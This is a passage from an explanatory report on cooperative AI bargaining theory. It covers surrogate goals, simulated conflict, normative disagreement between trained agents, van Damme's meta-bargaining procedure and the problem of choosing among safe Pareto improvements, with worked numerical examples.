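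To reach (5.2, 2.8) exactly, the parties have to change how both delegates bargain. If A lost nothing when talks failed and only B's delegate bargained as if the threat still stood, the disagreement point would be (0, −4) and the Nash solution would be (7, 3) (own calculation). A's delegate must therefore also bargain as if A would lose one unit if talks failed. Under the instructions in the desert dispute, both commissions likewise treat a harmless clash as a war.

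How much B must concede depends on what it knows about A's costs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* considers a threatener who has private information about the cost of each threat. If B overestimates what the real threat would cost A, A may still prefer it to the surrogate threat. B can reduce this risk by making the surrogate goal a more attractive target, but that weakens B's bargaining position. If A had no private information, an infinitesimal concession would be enough.

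In his original proposal, Baumann warned that if a target like B committed never to give in to threats, threateners might punish it to discourage others from doing the same. They would direct the punishment at what the target originally cares about, because this could deter it from changing its goals in the first place. He therefore recommended a surrogate goal that makes threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to achieve because the cost of carrying out a threat can change. Platinum spheres, his example of a surrogate target, would become cheaper with better mining technology.

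### Making the goal believable and stable

The threatener must also believe that the target cares about the surrogate goal. People usually infer what others want from what they do, but a well-designed surrogate goal barely affects behaviour unless somebody makes a threat. Baumann sees a trade-off, since spending resources on the goal could convince observers, but a surrogate goal is supposed to avoid such waste. He suggests that developers might avoid it by building AI systems whose goals others can inspect.

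Once the target has the new goal, it has a reason to hide that goal, because anyone who learns of it can use it for threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. If the threatener does not believe the announcement, it threatens the original goal and the target responds as it would have anyway, so the result is no worse than the default.

Threateners can also combine targets. In Baumann's platinum-sphere example, an extortionist might threaten the woman with both death and the sphere to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests letting her dread grow without limit as the sphere gets larger, so that the extortionist could raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. If her relatives also want her to live but adopt unrelated surrogate goals, a death threat may still be the best way to pressure the whole family at once.

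Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a surrogate goal would not last. Once the woman really cares about spheres, she has the same reason as before to protect what she cares about by inventing another surrogate goal, or she may remove her concern for spheres. Baumann replied that she could commit to not changing her goals again, for instance by valuing the new goals for their own sake, though he was unsure how to implement this. Concession equivalence avoids this problem because it requires only a fixed policy about threats, so she can keep her original goals.

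### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat surrogate threats like real ones. They used 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the model's user. Each had a version with a real threat and a version with a surrogate threat, in which the threatener would burn the same amount of its own money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its directory or face damaging rumours. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to each kind of threat.

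The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5, training it to answer surrogate threats as it or a stronger model had answered real ones. A third used separate prompts for three steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding real threat.
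3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

The separation in the last step matters because a model may be less likely to give in if it has information that its user faces no real harm. The improved outcome would then affect how the model bargains, which the surrogate goal is meant to prevent.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models.

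The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would behave. By default, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against both habits before the test could work. They tested only the target's side, since no threatener had to decide which threat to make.

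The models could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. This would show whether the surrogate goal leaves the target's bargaining position unchanged even when the target's responses to one kind of threat have no obvious equivalent for the other.

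### Simulated conflict

The parties can also keep their original goals and agree to replace the conflict itself. In simulated conflict, as DiGiovanni describes it, they commit to bargaining as they would have anyway and, if they fail to agree, to simulating the war and honouring the result instead of fighting. The lottery over a territory described earlier is a simple version. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup" as historical precedents, though he says they differ from SPIs in important ways. In counting coup, practised among peoples of the North American Plains, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy without killing him.

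Suppose that failed talks in the running example lead to a fight, which A wins with probability 0.6. The winner takes the whole resource, worth 10 to A or 6 to B, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 7 and B's by 6.4, whoever wins. The expected payoffs from the fight are (−1, −4), so the Nash solution is again (6.5, 3.5). A simulation with the same odds avoids the losses from fighting, so its expected payoffs are (6, 2.4). If talks still fail one time in five, the parties average (6.4, 3.28) with the simulation, instead of (5, 2) with a real fight (own calculations).

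A has a clearer reason to agree to the simulation than to a surrogate goal, because A avoids its own losses from fighting and keeps its chance of winning. The improvement is also larger, because the simulation awards the resource to one side, whereas a failure worth (0, 0) leaves it unused. However, the simulation also gives A more reason to break its promise to bargain as before. A failure now gives A nearly as much as a deal, so A would risk little by demanding more if it could change its demands.

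The parties need not agree on who would win. Even if B were certain of winning a real fight, it would expect only 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, less than the 2.4 it can expect from the simulation. If A were certain of winning, it would expect 3 from the fight, compared with 6 from the simulation (own calculations). Both would therefore accept the simulation, although it would not be safe in every case. If A would have won the fight but lost the simulation, it would get 0 instead of 3. The simulation is guaranteed to be safe only if its result matches what would have happened in a real fight. If fighting did little harm, optimistic parties might reject even an accurate simulation.

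Simulated conflict also needs more cooperation than a surrogate goal. B can adopt a surrogate goal on its own and let A choose which threat to make. A simulation has to bind both sides, and the loser must hand over the resource even though it could still fight.

### The justification gap

An SPI makes every party at least as well off as the default would have, but the parties could also choose an option other than these two. Caspar Oesterheld raised this problem in the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. DiGiovanni summarises it as the question of why the parties should use the SPI rather than such an alternative.

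The problem arises because Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the new game G′ only with the original game G, which the delegates play under the "default way of giving instructions". This leaves open how G′ compares with a third game G″ that the parties could have told their delegates to play instead.

In the running example, B could tell its delegate to reject any deal that gives it less than 5 units. Suppose A would give way with probability r and otherwise let the talks fail and carry out its threat. B would then average 5r − 4(1 − r), which is more than the 2.8 it gets from the SPI when r is above about 76% (own calculation). To choose between this instruction and the SPI, B has to estimate how likely A is to give way. SPIs spare the parties such estimates, as intended, only when the alternative is the default.

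One reply, which Oesterheld discusses as "decision factorization", is that a party can adopt a surrogate goal first and make its other bargaining decisions afterwards. On this view, B can adopt the goal and then let a delegate who really cares about it decide how tough to be, so B does not have to choose between the surrogate goal and a tough stance.

The order matters because the surrogate goal makes holding out more tempting for B itself. By default, B should hold out for 5 units only if the probability r that A gives way is at least two thirds, since 5r − 4(1 − r) must be at least 2. If B knows that a failed negotiation leaves it with 0, holding out yields 5r, which is more than 2.8 if r exceeds 56%. A delegate with the surrogate goal still counts a failure as −4, so its threshold remains two thirds (own calculations). If the delegate decides, it makes the choice B would have made without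 the surrogate goal, and the goal only makes a failure less harmful.

This reply applies only to decisions that a party can postpone. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's concern about someone who plans to hand over their affairs to an AI in 20 years and meanwhile makes many decisions differently because they expect the AI to have a surrogate goal. Some of these decisions may already have committed them to a tougher stance. The reply also does not show that adopting a surrogate goal is the best first step. B might do even better by first making a commitment that A cannot ignore (own analysis).

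Another reply is that the default is special because the other party can recognise it as a fair point of comparison. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument about retaliation, mentioned earlier, and Baumann's warning about punishment both support this. The risk of retaliation is a reason to avoid instructions that hurt the other side, but it does not exclude an alternative that benefits both parties more than the SPI does. The reply also depends on predicting how A will react.

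A more general answer is to find a change that improves on every way of bargaining. DiGiovanni suggests this approach and cites his work with Clifton and Macé as an attempt at it. If the same change helps no matter which strategies the parties start with, the choice of default no longer matters. If B prefers the tough instruction, it can keep that instruction and add a less harmful outcome for when A does not give way. The tough instruction is then a possible starting point for the SPI rather than an alternative to it.

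The improvement holds if both parties apply the change to strategies that are already fixed. But when B decides whether to take part, it must also consider whether A will choose a different strategy because B is taking part. DiGiovanni treats this incentive problem as separate from Oesterheld's gap. Even when an SPI is better for everyone whatever they would have done without it, a party may decline because it expects the others to bargain harder against those who accept.

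## When the parties disagree about what is fair

Talks can fail even without threats, bluffs or hidden information. In the running example with disagreement at (0, 0), suppose again that A claims its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 6.25 units and B claims its Nash share of 5. If neither concedes, both get nothing because of a gap of 1.25 units.

Each would rather give way than get nothing, because A would still get 5 units and B 3.75. But each does better if the other gives way. If A thinks B is more than 80% likely to give way, A should hold out, because 80% of 6.25 is 5. For B the threshold is 75% (own calculations). If both are that confident, they clash. A bargaining solution prevents this only if both parties apply the same one.

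### Choosing the principle that pays

A's claim rests on monotonicity and B's on IIA, and both axioms are reasonable. Each solution follows from its axioms, so further calculation will not show that either party has made a mistake.

Each party also has a self-interested reason to favor its axiom, because the choice of axiom changes its share by 1.25 units. If A were the one that could use only six units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give A 3.75 and B 6.25, and each would have a reason to adopt the other's argument (own calculation). Neither can easily tell whether the other is sincere, and their claims conflict either way.

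In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes a negotiation of this kind between his company and one 2,000 times its size. The larger company could buy ingredients much more cheaply, so the two could save $5 million by working together. The larger company asked for $4 million of this, arguing that money mattered less to it and so it needed more to gain the same utility. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up $4 million. Each side therefore had a principle that gave it 80% of the savings. In the end the larger company bought the smaller one, and they divided a bigger gain.

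The larger company wanted equal gains compared with no deal, and Nalebuff's side wanted equal sacrifices compared with getting everything. Experiments have not settled which principle people follow. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which people dividing tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices. But in data that Roth and Malouf published in 1979, eight of nine negotiations ended at or near equal gains.

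Nalebuff also shows that two parties can accept all four of Nash's axioms and still disagree. Nash applied the axioms to gains over the disagreement point, but one can also apply them to sacrifices, the amounts by which each party falls short of its ideal payoff. In the running example, the ideal payoffs are 10 for A and 6 for B. On the efficient frontier, the sacrifices 10 − a and 6 − b add up to 6. The set of possible sacrifices is not symmetric, because A can lose up to 10 units and B only 6. Adding outcomes in which B loses more makes it symmetric, and efficiency and symmetry then require each party to sacrifice 3 units. Under IIA, removing the added outcomes does not change the solution, which is (7, 3) (own calculations, following Nalebuff's method).

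A can therefore use the same axioms to justify a claim of 7 units as B can to justify a claim of 5, the incompatible demands from the first version of the example. A could defend measuring sacrifices by arguing that negotiators often judge an offer by what they had hoped for. B could reply that the disagreement point can occur, whereas the ideal point usually cannot. Nalebuff acknowledges this difference but thinks that either perspective can express a concern for fairness equally well.

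He then looks for solutions that give the same result from both perspectives, using a weaker version of IIA. Any efficient solution of this kind lies between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each party's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and maximises their sum. In the running example, this range extends from (6.25, 3.75) to (4, 6), so it excludes A's claim of 7 but includes both (6.25, 3.75) and (5, 5) (own calculations). Nalebuff gives one further axiom that singles out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and another that singles out the relative utilitarian one. A would prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, while B would prefer the relative utilitarian solution because it would raise B's claim from 5 units to 6.

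### Learning agents with incompatible norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in artificial agents. They imagined companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy the systems without first agreeing on common principles. They call it "normative disagreement" when independently trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions, which are formulas that rate outcomes for the parties as a group, for example by their total payoff.

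In one of their games, two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same composer. If both choose Bach, the payoffs are (4, 1), and if both choose Stravinsky, they are (2, 2). Bach gives the highest total and Stravinsky the most equal result. A fair coin toss between the two gives (3, 1.5) on average, which has the highest product of payoffs. In a symmetric version with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every welfare function that treats the players alike would recommend the coin toss. Reasonable norms can therefore disagree in the first game because it is asymmetric.

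The experiments compared two games of this type with two in which the players share one obvious idea of cooperation:

- Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma: both players can agree that mutual cooperation is the goal.
- Coin Game: two players move around a grid and earn 1 for every coin they collect, but a player loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Both do best if each collects only its own colour.
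- Iterated Bach or Stravinsky: the asymmetric version, played repeatedly.
- Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game: the players can collect one kind of coin only together, and this gives one of them more than the other. Each can collect another kind alone. Always collecting the joint coins gives the highest total, but a norm that values equality lets the disadvantaged player take some coins alone.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods that usually produce cooperation. In the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish the opponent. The agent follows the cooperative policy until it detects a defection. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs.

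In the first two games, these pairs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, pairs that followed the same norm did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different norms did much worse. The LOLA agents had no explicit norm, but in Bach or Stravinsky different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from runs with different outcomes failed to coordinate. Agents can therefore disagree about norms even if nobody has given them a theory of fairness.

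In the bargaining Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents also sometimes punished opponents who followed a different norm, mistaking them for defectors. In the running example, A might likewise see B's claim of 5 units as greedy because it exceeds the 3.75 that A considers fair.

To reduce such failures, Stastny and colleagues developed norm-adaptive agents, which have a list of acceptable norms. If such an agent detects that its opponent is following a different norm, it picks a norm from its list at random. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as a real defection. The table gives the scores in the bargaining Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and a score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two norms.

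| Norms of the player in one role | Other player: total payoff | Other player: equality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players had different fixed norms, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles but 0.92 in the other. Plausibly, the norms clash badly only when each favours the player who follows it (own interpretation). The same is true in the running example: if A claimed its Nash share of 5 and B its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 3.75, the claims would be compatible and leave 1.25 units unclaimed (own calculation). If this explanation is right, the self-serving choices that Nalebuff describes produce the worst combination of norms. In Bach or Stravinsky, however, two players get nothing even if each favours the other's preferred composer.

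A drawback of flexibility is that an agent that accepts either norm will end up following the equality norm if its opponent accepts nothing else. The opponent therefore has a reason to insist on that norm, and if both agents insist on their own preferred norms, they clash again.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is not specific to their algorithm. Suppose that (5, 5) and (6.25, 3.75) are both equilibria in the running example, but A plays its part in the second while B plays its part in the first. A cannot get more than 5, because otherwise it could have gained by deviating from the (5, 5) equilibrium. B cannot get more than 3.75, because otherwise it could have gained by deviating from the other equilibrium (own application of their result). To do better than (5, 3.75) when their norms differ, at least one party needs a strategy that an opponent can exploit. Without precautions,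 the result can be much worse than this limit, since each party may treat the other's behaviour as a violation and punish it indefinitely.

These experiments date from an earlier period of AI research, when the agents were small, had learned only one game, and could not discuss their norms. The designers also wrote the list of norms by hand, and the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might deliberate together about principles, for instance by choosing among the axioms behind bargaining solutions. Language models can hold such a discussion, but it may not lead them to agree, since the negotiators in Nalebuff's example could also discuss principles and each side used the discussion to defend its own claim to 80% (own analysis).

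### Van Damme's procedure for rival solutions

Parties who cannot agree on a solution might still agree on a way to reconcile their solutions. This is the idea behind van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Each party names a bargaining solution and claims what that solution would give it.
2. If the claims are incompatible, the parties rule out every outcome that gives either of them more than it has claimed.
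3. They apply both solutions to the remaining outcomes, which gives them new claims, and repeat the process.

The disagreement point stays at (0, 0) throughout. In the running example, A names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B names the Nash solution (own calculations):

| Round | Most that A can get | Most that B can get | A's claim | B's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6.25 | 5 |
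| 2 | 6.25 | 5 | 5.56 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.56 | 5 | 5.26 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.26 | 5 | 5.13 | 5 |

In round 2, the ideal point is (6.25, 5), so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution must satisfy b = 0.8a. Together with a + b = 10, this gives A about 5.56 units. A's lower claim reduces its ideal payoff in the next round, which lowers its next claim. The amount by which A's claim exceeds 5 falls by more than half each round, so the claims approach the Nash solution, (5, 5). B's claim never changes, because (5, 5) remains available in every round and, by IIA, remains the Nash solution.

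If the parties know that this procedure will decide the outcome, choosing which solution to name becomes a game. If both would otherwise name the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B could raise its payoff from 3.75 to 5 by naming the Nash solution instead. If B names the Nash solution, A gains nothing by naming a rule that favours A more. For example, the equal sacrifice solution would give A an initial claim of 7 units, but that claim would fall to 6, 5.5 and 5.25 in the following rounds (own calculations). Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. If both parties name it, neither can gain by naming another.

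The theorem applies only if the parties already accept the same feasible set and disagreement point, and each commits to the procedure before knowing whether it will like the result. Van Damme also restricts which solutions they may name. His procedure needs some restriction, because a party that named the rule "A always gets everything" would claim ten units in every round, and the claims would never meet (own analysis). Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a different procedure that lets any number of parties name any solution and also supports the Nash solution.

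The procedure is also not neutral between the axioms in dispute. It removes outcomes from the feasible set, and under IIA, removing unchosen outcomes makes no difference. A prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because it thinks its ability to use ten units should count. After the first round, the procedure treats A as if it could use only 6.25, just because A claimed that amount. A party that rejects IIA therefore has a similar reason to reject the procedure (own analysis).

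A might accept it anyway to avoid a clash. But A can foresee that it will get 5 units, the same as if it gave way at once. If A thinks B is more than 80% likely to give way, it will prefer to hold out, as it would have without the procedure.

Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out another weakness: the result is not always efficient. If A names the Nash solution and B names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A claims 5 units and B claims 3.75. Ruling out anything above these claims leaves (5, 3.75) as the best outcome for both, which wastes 1.25 units (own calculation). Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified procedure that leads to the same conclusions as van Damme's and has further desirable properties.

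Other procedures lead to other divisions. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, raise the disagreement point in stages until it approaches the efficient frontier. One way is to give each party the lower of the payoffs that the two solutions assign to it. In the running example, this moves the disagreement point to (5, 3.75) and leaves 1.25 units to divide. A can now get at most 6.25 and B at most 5, so B's limit of six no longer matters. Both solutions divide this remainder equally and pick (5.625, 4.375) (own construction and calculations). A would prefer this procedure, and B would prefer van Damme's.

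*A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* adds a procedure under which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium choice in every problem. The parties can therefore argue over procedures for the same reasons they argued over solutions. A procedure helps most if they commit to it before they know which procedure favours them, or if an institution they both already accept imposes it.

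### Whether safe Pareto improvements avoid the dispute

DiGiovanni argues that SPIs don't require the parties to agree on what is fair, because a Pareto improvement only requires each party to compare its own payoffs. Party A doesn't have to decide whether its gain matters more than party B's, and neither has to accept an axiom that favours the other. If both prefer a new outcome to conflict, they can adopt it for different reasons.

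DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under the SPI, the agents make the same demands, but if these clash, both try to take control without using the device. This makes the conflict less destructive but doesn't resolve their disagreement about the division, since their demands still add up to 130%.

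The running example allows a comparison with van Damme's procedure. Suppose that the parties keep their claims of 6.25 and 5 but commit to dividing five units if neither gives way, with 3 for A and 2 for B. They also commit to bargaining as if a clash still left them with nothing. The other five units go to waste (own calculations):

| What would happen by default | Default payoffs | Van Damme's procedure | SPI |
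|---|---|---|---|
| **B gives way** | 6.25, 3.75 | 5, 5 | 6.25, 3.75 |
| **A gives way** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Neither gives way** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 3, 2 |

Van Damme's procedure prevents the clash, and if neither party would have given way, both do better under it than under the SPI. But it is not an SPI, because A loses 1.25 units if B would have given way. The SPI never makes either party worse off, so A can accept it without abandoning its view of fairness or its hope that B will yield. But under the SPI the parties still clash as often as before and lose half the resource each time.

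DiGiovanni's claim therefore holds for the division of the resource itself, but fairness may still affect whether the parties accept an SPI. If B thinks that both should gain equally from any change, it may reject an arrangement that gives A 3 units and B only 2, as people sometimes reject small shares in the ultimatum game. One can reply that if B minds the inequality that much, its true payoff from the arrangement is lower than 2 and may even be negative, in which case the arrangement was never a Pareto improvement. This reply preserves the definition, but the parties then need to know how strongly each of them cares about fairness before they can tell whether a change is an SPI (own analysis).

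The dispute also becomes harder to avoid as the fallback improves. The parties could eliminate the remaining waste by choosing an efficient division for cases in which neither gives way. But choosing (5, 5) would give B its full claim after a clash, and choosing (6.25, 3.75) would give A its full claim. To choose anything in between, they would have to divide the same 1.25 units they clashed over (own analysis). Even the wasteful fallback of (3, 2) is open to dispute, because B would prefer (2, 3). DiGiovanni qualifies his claim for this reason, pointing to the SPI selection problem, which is the difficulty of agreeing on one SPI when the parties rank the available ones differently.

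## Choosing between several safe Pareto improvements

The Demand Game has only one SPI that changes anything, the instruction to play it unarmed. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the game to include another SPI by giving each country a second kind of unarmed demand. This works like the first kind, except that if both countries use it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert.

The parliaments can now tell their commissions to use either kind of demand, and both instructions avoid a war. In a draft of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer set the payoffs at −3 for each country after a war and 1 for each after an unarmed stand-off. Suppose that a peaceful annexation is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, the same as when only Aliceland makes a demand. A clash then has these results:

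| | Aliceland | Bobbesia |
|---|---|---|
| **Default: war** | −3 | −3 |
| **First SPI: stand-off** | 1 | 1 |
| **Second SPI: annexation** | 2 | 0 |

Both countries prefer either SPI to the default, but Aliceland prefers the second and Bobbesia the first. This disagreement creates the SPI selection problem. If they insist on different SPIs, their instructions do not match, so the commissions play the original game and may go to war.

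A country may also be unsure which SPI it prefers. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine one SPI that mostly improves on war and another that mostly improves on the other three outcomes. To compare them, a country needs to estimate how likely each outcome is, and SPIs were supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

### Accepting the other side's choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this difficulty but argue that a party can benefit from SPIs without solving it. The party can give a compliant instruction, which is an instruction to accept any SPI the other side asks for, provided that no further SPI could improve on it. If Bobbesia does this and Aliceland asks for the annexation, Bobbesia gets 0 after a clash instead of −3. They say that in many disputes, every SPI that can't be improved on further removes the conflict and so helps everyone.

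The compliant party may get very little, however. In the running example with A's threat in place, failed talks give (−1, −4). If B accepts any SPI, A can ask to replace this with (14, −4), in which B hands over four of its own units and is no better off than if A had carried out the threat. If B cannot hand over its own units, A can ask for at most (10, 0), and B gains four units. Compliance is safer for A because B can use only six units. The most B can ask for is therefore (4, 6), which still leaves A five units better off than after failed talks (own calculations). DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution that does not require a party to accept whatever the other asks for.

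Two compliant parties also need a rule for what happens when neither asks for anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a lesser problem, and a coin toss between the two SPIs would solve it. But a country that expects the other to comply would rather insist on its own favourite. Each country does best if it insists and the other complies, and both do worst if both insist, so choosing an SPI is a game of Chicken (own analysis). The stakes are lower than in the original dispute, because if both countries insist, they are no worse off than by default.

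They also suggest looking for a focal point. Once the commissions have set aside the dominated actions, the Demand Game is symmetric, so the countries might settle on a symmetric SPI. This favours the stand-off, which gives each country 1. Aliceland could object that the full game is not symmetric, because it can annex the desert peacefully and Bobbesia cannot. A and B have no obvious symmetry, since they differ in how much they can use and in how much a failure hurts them (own analysis).

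### Bargaining over improvements

Choosing an SPI can itself be treated as a bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld define the feasible set as the expected gains over default play that the available SPIs would give the parties. The disagreement point is (0, 0), because parties who cannot agree on an SPI play the original game and gain nothing.

Nash's theory requires the feasible set to be convex and compact. Convexity is easy to achieve, because a coin toss between two SPIs is also an SPI. For parties who can replace outcomes freely, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the expected payoffs from all SPIs form a convex polygon. Compactness can fail for token games, because the multiplier m in mv + b must be positive. Sometimes the parties would gain most if m were zero, which would make a player's payoff the same whatever happened. They can then get as close as they like to the best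 result but can't reach it.

In the extended Demand Game, the first SPI gives Aliceland and Bobbesia gains of (4, 4) after a clash, and the second gives (5, 3). If they agree on how likely a clash is, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both pick the first. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks a lottery that selects the second with probability 4/9, for average gains of about (4.44, 3.56), because Aliceland's highest possible gain is 5 and Bobbesia's is only 4 (own calculations). Aliceland therefore has a reason to invoke monotonicity and Bobbesia to invoke IIA, much as A and B did over the resource.

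The parties may also have less to bargain over than if they could agree on any outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which two players would by default end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4), but could instead agree on (3, 3). If each default outcome has probability 1/2, each player expects 2, so the agreement would give both players 1 more. But (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both efficient, so no SPI can change them, and the feasible set of gains contains only (0, 0).

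Some games have a single best SPI, so the players have no reason to dispute which one to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this for the version of Chicken where Player 1 gets 6 for daring alone. No other token game with payments that keeps the structure of the contest gives either player more than the best SPI does in any outcome.

### When beliefs about conflict cancel out

A party's estimate of an SPI's average value depends on how often it thinks conflict would occur by default, and the parties may disagree about this. But if the SPI replaces only one conflict outcome, some bargaining solutions do not depend on these beliefs (own derivation, here and in the rest of this subsection).

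Suppose that conflict gives the parties (c_A, c_B), and that an SPI replaces it with (x, y) and leaves every other outcome unchanged. A thinks that conflict would occur with probability p, and B thinks that it would occur with probability q. Their expected gains are

p(x − c_A) for A and q(y − c_B) for B.

A's belief p multiplies A's gain from every possible replacement by the same number, and B's belief q does the same to B's gains, just as changing the units of their utilities would. A scale-invariant solution therefore picks the same replacement for all positive values of p and q. In Nash's product, the factor pq is the same for every replacement, so it does not change which one has the largest product. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula, p and q cancel because each party's gain is divided by that party's largest possible gain.

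The table shows which replacement each rule picks for a conflict at (−1, −4), if B can pay extra:

| Rule | p = q | p = 0.20, q = 0.25 | p = 0.10, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Egalitarian | 6.5, 3.5 | 7.33, 2.67 | 9.71, 0.29 |
| Equal sacrifice | 9, 1 | 8.44, 1.56 | 6.86, 3.14 |

The egalitarian rule requires p(x + 1) = q(y + 4). If A thinks conflict is unlikely, it needs a larger improvement to match B's expected gain, so the rule gives A more. This gives A a reason to claim that the talks would almost certainly succeed. Under equal sacrifice, A would want to claim the opposite. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, neither party can gain by misstating its belief, and neither needs to reveal it.

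The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky replacements, (6.5, 3.5) and (8, 2), are the same deals that these rules picked when A's threat set the disagreement point. Conflict is the disagreement point in both problems, so a threat that improves A's deal also improves A's position in choosing an SPI. The players can also disagree again about which rule to use. If A claims its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 8 and B claims its Nash share of 3.5, their claims add up to 11.5 units, but each deal divides only 10.

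Less is at stake in this second dispute, because the replacement matters only if conflict would have occurred. If p is 0.20, getting 8 instead of 6.5 is worth only 0.3 units to A on average. If the parties fail to agree on any SPI, A loses the 1.5 units it could expect to gain from (6.5, 3.5). A party that weighs these amounts has good reason to compromise, although it may still hope the other will compromise first.

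### When several outcomes change

The derivation depends on A's belief multiplying all of A's gains by the same number. If an SPI replaces two outcomes, A's expected gain is a sum weighted by A's beliefs, so those beliefs can change which SPI the parties choose. The analysis and calculations in this subsection are this report's own, except where a source is named.

Suppose talks can fail over price or delivery, and A carries out its threat in either case. Both parties put the overall risk of failure at 20%, but A puts the risk at 15% for price and 5% for delivery, while B puts it at 5% for price and 15% for delivery.

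If they replaced both failures with (6.5, 3.5), each would expect to gain 1.5 units. They could instead replace a failure over price with (14, −4) and a failure over delivery with (4, 6). A would then expect to gain 0.15 × 15 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 units, and B would expect to gain 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. This arrangement is the Nash solution. In effect, the parties bet on how the talks would have failed, and each collects in the case it considers more likely. The arrangement is still an SPI because B gets −4 after a failure over price, the same as by default. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is only slightly different, giving about (12.9, −2.9) after a failure over price.

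A party can now gain by misstating its beliefs. B thinks a failure over price is one third as likely as a failure over delivery. If B claimed it was 80% as likely, the Nash solution would give B about 2.1 units more after a failure over price and leave B's payoff after a failure over delivery unchanged.

Beliefs about the overall risk still cancel out if the parties agree on the relative odds of the outcomes that the SPI replaces, though the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions may depend on those odds. For example, if both parties thought that failures over price and delivery were equally likely, A could put the total risk at 10% and B at 30% without changing either solution.

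Token games usually change several outcomes at once, so the players' beliefs can also determine whether a game has no selection problem or a severe one. In Chicken with Concede, the token game described earlier converts every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If both players consider the four default outcomes equally likely, both prefer this SPI to any other, and each gains 2.5 on average. But if each expects to dare alone and get 5, neither expects to gain from the token game, because it leaves a payoff of 5 unchanged. Player 1 would then rather add 2 to all its own payoffs and leave Player 2's unchanged, and Player 2 would prefer the reverse. Each can gain the full 2 units only if the other gains nothing.

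Parties could choose an SPI without using probabilities by maximizing the smallest improvement across all parties and outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a computer can find this SPI efficiently if the parties can replace outcomes freely. The rule compares one party's gain with another's, so, like the egalitarian solution, it depends on the units of utility. It also doesn't help parties choose if the default might lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome, as in the Demand Game, because the smallest improvement is then always zero.

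Selling a security to an outside bettor is an exception among token games. Each player receives a fixed share of the price, so its gain does not depend on what the other player does or on the players' own beliefs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld divide the price equally, but in their example from ordinary Chicken, any division of the two thirds of a unit would be an SPI as long as neither player got a negative share. The players could therefore still argue over how to divide it.

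### How often random games allow an SPI

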